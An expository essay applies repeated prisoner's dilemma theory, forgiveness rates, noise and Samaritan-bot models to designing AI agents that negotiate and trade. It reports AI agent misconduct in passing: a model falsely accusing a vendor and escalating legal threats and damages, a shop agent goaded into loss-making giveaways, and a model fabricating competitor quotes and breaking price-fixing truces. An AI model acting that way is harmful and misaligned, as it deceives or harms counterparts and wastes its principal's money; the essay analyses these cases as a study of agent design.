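# Designing AI agents that are generous without being exploitable

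## The choice an agent faces when the other side does not cooperate

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or firm, called its principal. It may order stock, negotiate a price or divide a budget with other agents. The party it deals with, human or machine, is its counterpart. Counterparts sometimes fail to do their part, and the agent's designer has to decide how it will respond. An agent that overlooks every failure invites counterparts to take advantage of it, but one that retaliates every time can turn a single mistake into a prolonged conflict. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their models.

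Purchasing illustrates the problem well because firms already use AI there. Revilla and Saenz, in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe AI as starting to play a major role in how companies bargain with suppliers, after an early phase of automating low-value tasks. Suppose an agent that stocks a vending machine has paid a wholesaler for drinks due on Monday, and they have not arrived by Tuesday. The agent can place its next order as usual, order nothing more from this wholesaler until the drinks arrive, or penalise the wholesaler, for instance by paying a lawyer to pursue damages.

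In one simulation, an agent went straight to threatening legal action over an order that the vendor had in fact sent. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, checked its inventory once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the vendor had charged its account and sent nothing. Haiku emailed every day, cutting its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Although the model is long out of date, agents still face this kind of situation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page on the test's successor, the simulation now includes delayed and failed deliveries as well as adversarial suppliers, so an agent has to handle both honest lateness and dishonest dealing in the same simulated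 year.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment payoff) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually add that 2R > T + S, so that two players do better by cooperating throughout than by taking turns defecting.

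The simplest version is the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* sets out in terms of two numbers. Cooperating costs the giver c and gives the other side b, with b larger than c, and defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent's payoffs are these:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
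|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 (R) | −1 (S) |
| **Agent defects** | 3 (T) | 0 (P) |

In a single round, the agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the counterpart does. If the counterpart cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. The counterpart can reason the same way, and if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

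Cooperation can pay when the two parties are likely to meet again. Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that they meet again after each round, so that a relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ is 0.9. Suppose the counterpart copies the agent's last move. By cooperating, the agent gives up c now and gains b in the next round, if there is one. Cooperation therefore pays when δb > c, which with these numbers means δ > 1/3. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak derive the condition differently in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*. A permanent defector facing such a copier earns T once and P in every later round, an average of (1 − δ)T + δP per round, which is less than R once δ is large enough. With the payoffs above, the threshold is again 1/3.

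This argument fails if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even without a known last round, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The folk theorem shows that, for large enough δ, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least P can arise in equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Permanent mutual defection is one such equilibrium. The theory does not identify one right way to play, which leaves room for rival designs.

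### Basic strategies and kinds of error

A strategy is a rule that fixes what a player does in every round, given what has happened so far. The unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever the other side does. Its opposite always defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other side's last move. Over a relationship with δ = 0.9, and with nobody making mistakes, the player using the strategy on the left can expect these totals:

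| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| **Always defect** | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | −1 | 20 |

Tit-for-tat does as well as the unconditional cooperator with cooperative partners and loses almost nothing to a defector. But to outscore defectors in a group, it needs other tit-for-tat players. In an example from Hilbe and colleagues with the same payoffs and δ, one tit-for-tat player among nine defectors averages −0.10 per round, a little less than the defectors. When two of the ten play tit-for-tat, they average 0.13 each and the defectors average 0.07.

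Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), 14 entrants submitted programs to play 200 rounds against one another, a copy of themselves and a program that moved at random, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit-for-tat had the highest total score, and it won again in a field of 63 whose entrants did not know how long matches would last. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that it won without outscoring any opponent head to head. When they re-sorted the first tournament's scores into a two-stage competition, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the time. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code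 running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, but it lost its lead when 1% of moves went wrong, and in a field of 272 strategies no program from the original tournament finished higher than 16th. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can do well among mostly cooperative players, but poor evidence that one rule suits every market.

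Noise means moves that go wrong, and the error rate ε is the chance of one in any given round. An implementation error is a move that comes out differently from what the player intended, as when the wholesaler loads the drinks but the van breaks down. A perception error is a move that the other side misreads. Haiku made a perception error, and so did other models. Backlund and Petersson traced most of the failures in their simulation to models that assumed an order had been delivered once the expected date came, though the goods might arrive later that day. Either kind of error is dangerous for a strict copier, because one error between two tit-for-tat players sets off a string of retaliation. An agent that finds an empty shelf may be unable to tell whether the van broke down, it checked the stock too early, or the wholesaler was dishonest.

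### Generosity, forgiveness and exploitation

Three probabilities describe any strategy that reacts only to the counterpart's last move: the chance of cooperating in the first round (y), after the counterpart has cooperated (p), and after it has defected (q, the forgiveness rate). The unconditional cooperator has (y, p, q) = (1, 1, 1), always-defect has (0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat has (1, 1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat has (1, 1, q) with q between 0 and 1, so it opens by cooperating, always returns cooperation, and sometimes cooperates after a defection.

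An agent is generous when it gives a benefit that strict tit-for-tat would withhold, and accepts that it may finish with less than its counterpart. In repeated play, the most important form of generosity is forgiving a defection. An agent can also be generous by relying on a counterpart's good record elsewhere when the last dealing between the two went badly.

Exploitation needs a narrower definition than it has in ordinary speech. A counterpart exploits an agent when it gains more by defecting than it would by cooperating, and does so at the agent's expense. An unconditional cooperator is exploitable in this sense, because a counterpart that switches from cooperating to defecting raises its own total from 20 to 30 and lowers the agent's from 20 to −10. Tit-for-tat is not. A permanent defector outscores it 3 to −1, but would have earned 20 by cooperating. An agent can therefore be outscored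 without being exploited, and a designer trying to prevent the first will build a different agent from one trying to prevent the second.

The test also depends on δ. When δ is below 1/3, defecting is the better choice even against tit-for-tat, because future retaliation matters too little to outweigh the immediate gain. An agent that is safe with its regular wholesaler may therefore be vulnerable to a seller it will never meet again.

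### Withholding cooperation and costly punishment

Much of the literature uses "punish" for two acts that need separate names. When Hilbe and colleagues write of players punishing a defector, they mean that the players defect in later rounds. This is withholding cooperation, which denies the defector a benefit but imposes no further loss. In the donation game, it saves the agent c, and the counterpart goes without b. In costly punishment, which is not part of the donation game, the agent gives up some of its own payoff to make the counterpart worse off. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* treats costly punishment as a separate mechanism, which researchers study mainly in one-off, anonymous encounters where neither repeated dealing nor reputation can sustain cooperation. An agent deals with a regular supplier repeatedly,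 so if it punishes the supplier, it needs a reason why withholding cooperation would not be enough.

The difference between withholding and punishing is clearest when the agent is mistaken. Suppose the counterpart cooperated, the agent misread this as a failure to cooperate, and the counterpart cooperates again in the next round. If the agent withholds, it gets 3 and the counterpart gets −1, for a joint total of 2, half the 4 that mutual cooperation would have produced. If the agent also gives up 1 to take 3 from the counterpart, they end on 2 and −4, and their joint total of −2 is worse than if they had never interacted.

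Whether an agent is withholding a benefit or imposing a loss depends in practice on what the counterpart was already entitled to. Not placing next month's order withholds a benefit, but cancelling an order that the wholesaler has packed and loaded imposes a loss. Claiming a refund for goods that never came does neither, since it only puts the buyer back where it started. If Haiku had been right about the facts, its claim for $272.50 would have been a refund of this kind, but the $30,500 it sought for "total business destruction" would have gone beyond one.

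### Who bears the loss

When an AI agent cooperates with a defector, its principal usually bears the loss, whereas in the textbook game the cooperating player does. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of the company's Claude model. In the first phase, employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss to the business. Newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks in a second phase, but the agent's eagerness to please still left it vulnerable to the more adversarial testers. Anthropic had also made a second agent chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, yet this manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training models to be helpful. Whatever the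 cause, a principal might reasonably want a say in how generous an agent is with the principal's money.

Principals may not notice when their agent bargains poorly, either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The researchers repeated the market, with some runs simulated, and varied which model represented whom. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. Participants still rated both models' deals as equally fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large gaps between models in the deals they obtained for their users. Poor bargaining is not strictly exploitation, since nobody in these markets need have defected, but the principal bears the loss in both cases.

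Sometimes the agent exploits its counterpart instead. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, running a simulated vending business, invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined price-coordination schemes and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. An agent that behaves this way is unlikely to be too generous, and making it harder to exploit would not protect the people it deals with.

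### Five positions

There are five main answers to what an agent should do when its counterpart defects. One is to cooperate regardless, accepting some exploitation so as never to start or prolong a feud. Another is to forgive at a calculated rate, often enough to repair errors but too seldom for steady defection to pay. Some theorists prefer an agent that no counterpart can outscore, which Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a "rival", ideally one that can still settle into mutual cooperation. A fourth answer is indirect reciprocity, where the agent decides partly by how its counterpart has treated third parties. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a system where individuals judge one another's conduct and those in good standing are likelier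 to receive help. The last answer is that a machine should not punish people, or in a stronger version even refuse to cooperate with them, however it deals with other machines.

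## The case for agents that always cooperate

An agent that always cooperates cannot start a feud or keep one going. Suppose it plays against a tit-for-tat player and one of them defects by accident. If the other player made the error, both cooperate in the next round. If the agent made it, the other player retaliates once, then cooperates again because the agent cooperated during the retaliation. With b = 3 and c = 1, the error reduces the pair's total payoff by at most 4. Between two tit-for-tat players, the same error starts a feud that reduces it by about 20 when δ is 0.9, unless a second error stops the feud.

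Such an agent also cannot accuse anyone wrongly, because it does not act on what it perceives, so a perception error changes nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier over drinks that were already on their way. An unconditional cooperator in its place would have placed its next order as usual. Such an agent needs no record of anyone's past conduct, and its counterparts can predict exactly what it will do.

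Cooperating with a defector also creates value, since the defector gains 3 and the agent's principal loses only 1. A charity or public body that counts everyone's gains equally might accept that loss. A shop would probably want something in return, such as evidence that its agent's generosity eventually makes other people cooperate. Moral arguments against ever withholding cooperation from people do not depend on the payoffs.

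The most ambitious claim for agents that always cooperate is that they could lead people to cooperate too. People learn how to behave partly by copying one another, and an unconditional cooperator always sets an example of cooperation. A tit-for-tat agent surrounded by defectors ends up defecting, so people who watch it see one more defector. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an overview of research on mixed human and AI populations, cites models in which a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation.

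### Samaritan and discriminatory agents

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models a population of 100 people and a varying number of AI agents. Everyone plays one-shot donation games with everyone else, so nobody can retaliate. Each person either cooperates or defects and can change strategy by imitating others, but the AI agents never change. A Samaritan AI cooperates with everyone, while a discriminatory AI knows in advance what each person will do and cooperates only with cooperators.

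To imitate, a person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player and copies that player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns. β is the intensity of selection, a term from biology, where payoffs stand for reproductive success. When β is 0, people ignore payoffs and copy half the time. When β is large, they almost always copy players who earn more and almost never copy players who earn less. Booker and colleagues call populations with a low β "slow-moving" and those with a high β "fast-moving", though β measures how strongly payoffs influence people, which is not quite the same as how quickly people change.

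Samaritans do nothing to make cooperation pay. They give b to everyone, and only cooperators bear the cost of giving, so human defectors stay ahead by c. With c = 1, a defector who looks at a cooperator copies it 47% of the time when β is 0.1, 27% when β is 1, and less than 1% when β is 5. What Samaritans add is more cooperators to look at. Let a be the share of AI agents in a very large population and h the share of people who cooperate. People stop cooperating when they copy human defectors, and start when they copy human cooperators or Samaritans. These flows balance when

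h = a / [(1 − a)(e^(βc) − 1)],

and if the formula gives more than 1, everyone ends up cooperating.

Discriminatory agents work the other way round. Each one does whatever the person facing it does, so no defector ever sees one cooperate and learns from it. But cooperators now collect b from a share a of the players they meet, and defectors do not. Cooperation therefore pays once ab > c, which with b = 3 and c = 1 means that AI agents must make up more than a third of the population. The equations give these long-run shares of people cooperating, provided that some cooperate at the start:

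| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20% Samaritan** | 100% | 15% | 0.2% |
| **40% Samaritan** | 100% | 39% | 0.5% |
| **20% discriminatory** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **40% discriminatory** | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The better design therefore depends on β. Samaritans influence people who will copy a cooperator despite its lower payoff, and fewer people do so as β rises. Discriminatory agents influence people only through payoffs, so they need people who respond to payoffs. In a very large population, even a slight advantage eventually wins, which is why β makes no difference to the last two rows. In a population of 100, chance can outweigh a slight advantage. Booker and colleagues found that in a population of this size, Samaritans produced much more cooperation at β = 0.1, even when there were fewer of them, while discriminatory agents did better when β was high. Samaritans also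 did well at low β when people interacted only with neighbours on a grid or on a network with a few highly connected members. At high β on that network, they barely prevented complete defection.

The comparison favours the discriminatory design by assuming that the AI never misjudges anyone. If it misjudges one person in ten, in either direction, the share of AI agents needed to make cooperation worthwhile rises from 33% to 42%. At the 40% share in the table, cooperation would then fall from 100% to zero. A Samaritan doesn't have this weakness because it makes no judgements.

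*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, also found more cooperation when people who could tell AI agents from humans disregarded the agents' performance. The equations above suggest that, with 20% Samaritans and β = 1, this would raise human cooperation from 15% to 27%, because a defector who ignores performance copies a Samaritan half the time after looking at one.

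### Networks, tipping points and bargaining

Generous bots can reduce human cooperation on a network. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, simulated a fully mixed population of 500 players, who all interacted with one another, and a grid of 100,000 players, who each interacted with eight neighbours. Bots made up as much as half of each population and cooperated in 90% of their moves. When payoffs had little effect on whom people copied, the bots raised human cooperation in both settings. When payoffs had a strong effect, the bots could not stop defection from taking over in the fully mixed population, and on the grid they destroyed cooperation that people would have sustained without them.

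Without bots, cooperators on the grid survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another, and defectors on the edge of a cluster have few people to exploit. But bots scattered across the grid give defectors someone to exploit everywhere, so defectors earn the most and their neighbours copy them. Si and colleagues call the bots "a breeding ground for defectors". This happened even though the dilemma was mild. In donation-game terms, clusters could form without bots only when b was more than about 8.7 times c, compared with three times in the worked example here.

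Si and colleagues did find one arrangement in which bots helped under strong imitation. If players choose a probability of cooperating and then cooperate or defect at random with that probability, a bot set to cooperate 90% of the time sometimes defects, earns a high payoff, and attracts imitators, who then also cooperate 90% of the time. But this requires people to copy the bot's underlying probability just after seeing it defect, when real observers would be more likely to copy the defection.

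A small committed minority can tip a whole population into cooperating in some games but not in others. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) compared several games by replacing some players with "zealots", who always cooperate. In the stag hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, the other players switched abruptly from almost no cooperation to full cooperation once zealots reached about 15% of the population. The prisoner's dilemma had no such tipping point. Zealots are most effective when players only need assurance that others will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that assurance gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate, because defecting against a cooperator has a higher payoff.

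A bargaining model gives a similar result for agents that make offers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum and a receiver accepts or refuses it. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Proposers offered either 50% or 10%, and receivers either insisted on 50% or accepted 10%. The model had 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who learned by imitating others in the same role. Song and colleagues then added AI agents to one role or the other.

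At β = 0.1, one AI proposer that always offered half was enough to make human proposers fair, though human receivers only partly came to insist on fairness. At β = 100, no number of generous AI proposers affected either group. About 58 AI receivers that refused low offers brought about full fairness. Only about eight AI proposers were needed to do the same if they offered half to receivers who would insist on it and 10% to the rest. Generous proposers fail because they offer half to every receiver, so receivers gain nothing by insisting on a fair share, and low offers remain profitable. Song and colleagues call both the generous proposers and the strict receivers "Samaritan", but only the proposers resemble an unconditional cooperator. A strict receiver that refuses a low offer gives up 10% of the sum to deny the proposer 90%, which is closer to costly punishment.

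### The subsidy to defectors

People cannot reciprocate in any of these models, yet unconditional generosity may hurt reciprocators most. Suppose a fraction *a* of the population are bots that always cooperate, a fraction *x* are people who play tit-for-tat, and the rest are people who always defect. Everyone plays everyone else for many rounds without errors, so the first round hardly affects the average payoff.

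A tit-for-tat player earns b − c per round with bots and with other tit-for-tat players, and nothing with defectors, for an average of (a + x)(b − c). A defector earns b from each bot and nothing from anyone else, for an average of ab. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better only if (a + x)(b − c) > ab, which simplifies to

x > ac/(b − c).

With b = 3, c = 1 and bots at 20% of the population, reciprocators must exceed 10%. Without bots, any share above zero is enough. The average payoffs per round when 20% are bots are these:

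| Share playing tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat player | Defector | Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| **10%** | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| **20%** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The bots help tit-for-tat players too, but they help defectors more, because defectors take the benefit and give nothing back. In the first row, the bots lose their principals money on average and make defection the most profitable strategy. The effect persists in shorter relationships. When δ is 0.9, the share of reciprocators needed to outdo defectors rises from about 5.6% of the population without bots to 15.6% with them, again an increase of 10 percentage points. If bots make up two-thirds of the population or more, defectors do at least as well as tit-for-tat players even if all the remaining players reciprocate.

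Human generosity can have the same effect. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that kinder strategies can sometimes invade a population of tit-for-tat players. If players make no errors, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so their share can drift upwards. With these payoffs, once unconditional cooperators outnumber tit-for-tat players by more than two to one, defectors can return and prosper.

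Defenders of unconditional cooperation can reasonably reply that the subsidy is small when bots are few. At 2% of the population, bots raise the threshold for reciprocators by only one percentage point. The subsidy also doesn't change which strategy does better when reciprocators are already common. And if people do not care much about payoffs, defectors' higher earnings will attract few imitators. In the first row of the table, defectors earn 0.1 more than reciprocators. At β = 1, a reciprocator who compares itself with a defector copies it 52.5% of the time, only slightly above chance. Small biases add up over many rounds of copying, but other influences on behaviour can easily outweigh them.

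A study of electricity use partly supports the defenders. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) modelled software agents that schedule household appliances when prices rise with demand. Everyone gains if households take turns, but each is tempted to run its appliances at the most convenient time. Households that adopted cooperative agents were not at an inherent disadvantage, and partial adoption could still improve the overall outcome. Under some conditions, however, the households without agents gained disproportionately. These agents coordinate through shared signals rather than simply giving to everyone, so they are a more favourable case than the bots in the calculation.

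The Samaritan models let people copy a generous machine but include no reciprocators for its generosity to undercut, while the subsidy calculation includes reciprocators but doesn't let anyone copy the bots. In a model with both, people who copied the bots would become unconditional cooperators, and defectors could exploit them too. Bots that withhold cooperation from persistent defectors but forgive occasional lapses would avoid most of the subsidy to defectors.

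### How people actually learn

Both sides of this argument depend on β, a number that the modeler chooses and usually sets to the same value for everyone. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that most work on the evolution of cooperation assumes that everyone learns in the same way.

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), however, measured human imitation in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They had 400 students play 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16 on a virtual grid. Each round, students made one choice that applied to all four neighbours, then saw what those neighbours had chosen and earned. The game was a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, the same ratio as in the worked example. Students were more likely to switch to a neighbour's choice the more that neighbour had earned, and the best estimate of β was 1.20.

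The effect of that number depends on the stakes. Defecting against four neighbours saved a student €0.40 a round. If β is per euro, multiplying it by that saving gives 0.48, which replaces βc in the Samaritan formula. With 20% Samaritans, the formula then predicts that about 41% of people will cooperate. This is rough because the students compared themselves with their best-performing neighbours, not random ones, but it puts their imitation between the weak imitation that favours Samaritans and the strong imitation that defeats them. Stakes ten times as high would put it firmly in the strong range if β per euro stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it would.

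The students also did much that imitation cannot explain. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as the student, leaving nobody different to copy, cooperators still switched 28% of the time and defectors 25%. Most models assume such spontaneous changes are rare. These changes support the defenders' claim that payoffs are only part of what motivates people, but weaken the claim that people will follow a good example. Even students whose neighbours had all cooperated then cooperated less than half the time.

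Later work casts more doubt on the example-setting argument. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the same 400 students' choices. The chance that a student would cooperate rose with the number of cooperating neighbours if the student had just cooperated, but fell if the student had just defected. If people treat bots as they treated these neighbours, surrounding defectors with generous bots would make them less likely to reform, even though they are the people Samaritans need to convert.

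Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested imitation more directly with 144 people. All of them saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 also saw their neighbours' earnings. Those 80 were more likely to copy a more successful neighbour, especially when the gap in earnings was large, and they cooperated slightly less. A designer who wants generous agents to set an example might therefore avoid publicising how much people earn by exploiting them. Neighbours' cooperation had only a modest effect, with each additional cooperating neighbour raising a person's chance of cooperating by about 3 percentage points, compared with 35 for having cooperated in the previous round.

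In both experiments the neighbours were other people, who changed their minds often. An agent that cooperates every time for months might have more influence, or people might get used to taking advantage of it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the link between short experiments and long-run models of mixed populations among the field's open questions.

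## The case for forgiving at a calculated rate

Generous tit-for-tat is the simplest agent that withholds cooperation from persistent defectors but forgives occasional lapses. Its defenders argue that the forgiveness rate, q, should be high enough to restore cooperation after a mistake but low enough that nobody gains by defecting, and that a designer can calculate both effects.

### How noise defeats tit-for-tat

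Suppose a buyer and a seller both play tit-for-tat, and each makes the wrong move by accident 1% of the time. They cooperate until one of them, say the buyer, defects by accident. In the next round the seller copies that defection, while the buyer copies the seller's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until another error either restores mutual cooperation or leaves both defecting until the next error. In the long run they spend a quarter of rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns, so each cooperates in only half of all rounds.

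A short formula gives the long-run cooperation rate of any two identical players who react only to the last move. Let p′ and q′ be a player's chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, once errors have had their effect. With error rate ε, they are

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p and q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If each player cooperates in a share s of rounds, then s must equal p′s + q′(1 − s), because the other side cooperated in a share s of the preceding rounds and defected in the rest. Solving for s gives

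s = q′ / (1 − p′ + q′).

For tit-for-tat, p′ is 1 − ε and q′ is ε, so s is one half for any error rate above zero, however small. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise, and that some unconditional generosity can remedy this without exposing a player to exploitation. With b = 3 and c = 1, noise cuts the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players from 2 to 1 each per round. With the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, it falls from 3 to 2.25, the 25% loss described in *Forgiveness Math*, Discover magazine's account of the early research. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise also made people cooperate less with a partner who followed strict tit-for-tat.

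The decline takes time, however. When errors are rare, a pair needs a long relationship before its cooperation rate gets near 50%. The table gives the share of rounds in which each of two identical players cooperates:

| Forgiveness rate (q) | 1% errors, ten rounds on average | 1% errors, long run | 5% errors, ten rounds on average | 5% errors, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (tit-for-tat)** | 91.5% | 50% | 73.7% | 50% |
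| **0.1** | 95.2% | 91.5% | 81.5% | 73.7% |
| **1/3** | 97.6% | 97.1% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| **1 (always cooperate)** | 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

Forgiveness works by ending feuds early. If agents forgive with probability q, each defection provokes another with probability 1 − q, so one accident leads to about 1/q defections, including the accident itself. That is ten when q is 0.1 and three when q is 1/3. Short relationships limit feuds between tit-for-tat agents in the same way. A 10% chance of moving to a new partner ends as many feuds as a 10% chance of forgiveness, which is why 91.5% and 73.7% each appear twice in the table.

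Only one side needs to forgive. If an agent with q = 1/3 plays a strict tit-for-tat player and both err 1% of the time, then by the formula's logic both cooperate about 95% of the time. The agent averages 1.88 per round, slightly less than its counterpart's 1.92 but almost twice the 1.00 it would have earned by playing tit-for-tat itself.

Players can also repair errors with rules that look at more than the other side's last move. Under contrition, for example, a player accepts retaliation for its own mistake, and under win-stay lose-shift, it repeats a move that worked well and otherwise changes. Generous tit-for-tat has the advantage that it needs almost no information and its limits are easy to work out.

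### The ceiling on forgiveness

A counterpart facing this agent weighs an immediate cost against a later benefit. Cooperating costs it c now. If there is a next round, which happens with probability δ, the agent will then cooperate for certain instead of with probability q, and this is worth b(1 − q) to the counterpart. The agent reacts only to the last move, so the choice has no further effects. Cooperation therefore pays as long as δb(1 − q) is at least c, which means

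q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.63. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, give the same value for generous tit-for-tat, and derive a counterpart for reputation systems that they call Generous Scoring. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, reach the ceiling by another route, comparing a cooperator with a permanent defector. The defector receives b in the first round and, in each later round, receives b with probability q. Over a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average, a counterpart that always cooperates earns 20, and so does the agent. If the counterpart always defects and nobody makes errors, the totals are these:

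| Forgiveness rate (q) | Permanent defector | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | −1 |
| **0.1** | 5.7 | −1.9 |
| **1/3** | 12 | −4 |
| **0.63 (the ceiling)** | 20 | −6.7 |
| **1** | 30 | −10 |

An agent with q = 1/3 loses four times as much to a permanent defector as tit-for-tat does, but the defector would still score 8 more by cooperating. The defector therefore outscores the agent without exploiting it, by the definition of exploitation used here.

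Outside the donation game there are two limits, and the agent has to respect both. In a long relationship they are

q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The first limit deters a counterpart from defecting once and then returning to cooperation. The counterpart gains T − R immediately but loses R − S in the next round unless the agent forgives. The second limit deters permanent defection. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the ceiling is 1/3. This is the classic recommendation to forgive one defection in three. According to Discover, Molander had already reached that figure by trial and error.

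Because the two limits differ, a designer has to test the agent against occasional defectors as well as permanent ones. With Axelrod's payoffs and q set at 0.4, a permanent defector averages 2.6 per round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a counterpart that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3.1, so it gains by exploiting the agent.

An agent that remembers more rounds can treat isolated defections more leniently. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied agents that count a counterpart's defections over the last n rounds of a very long relationship. Full cooperation is stable if each defection in memory lowers the agent's maximum chance of cooperating by c/(nb). With b = 3, c = 1 and a memory of three rounds, the agent can cooperate with probability up to 0.89 after one defection, 0.78 after two and 0.67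 after three. Cooperation remains stable even against counterparts with longer memories or more complicated strategies. Almost all of these strategies also stay close to equilibrium when errors are very rare.

### How errors lower the ceiling

The ceiling so far assumes that the agent carries out its own decisions perfectly. If it errs at rate ε, it sometimes defects on a cooperator and sometimes rewards a defector by accident. The difference that a counterpart's cooperation makes to the agent's next move then shrinks from 1 − q to (1 − 2ε)(1 − q), and the ceiling becomes

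q ≤ 1 − c/[δb(1 − 2ε)].

With 5% errors, the ceiling falls from 0.63 to about 0.59. Errors in reading the counterpart's moves have the same effect as errors in carrying out the agent's own. The ceiling reaches zero at an error rate of about 31%, and beyond that even tit-for-tat cannot make cooperation worthwhile.

More noise also makes forgiveness more valuable. In relationships averaging ten rounds, moving from tit-for-tat to q = 1/3 raises cooperation by about 6 percentage points when the error rate is 1% and about 15 points when it is 5%. A designer therefore faces a tighter limit when forgiveness would help most. Reducing the agent's own errors, for example by having it check a delivery record before it responds, loosens that limit and makes forgiveness less necessary.

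An agent that deals with many parties can also confuse one with another. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models players who sometimes respond to their current partner as if it were the previous one. In one example, a permanent defector is on a grid with 24 conditional cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 50% chance of such a mix-up before each interaction. Defection spread to all the cooperators when they played tit-for-tat, but the damage stayed near the defector when they forgave defections with probability q = 1/3.

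But this kind of confusion also lowered the maximum rate at which cooperators could forgive and still out-earn a defector. Among 16 players who all dealt with one another, those with q = 1/3 out-earned a single defector only while the chance of a mix-up was below 41%. The forgiveness rate that gave cooperators the largest lead over the defector was zero without mix-ups, rose when mix-ups were rare and fell again when they were common, so more confusion does not always call for more forgiveness.

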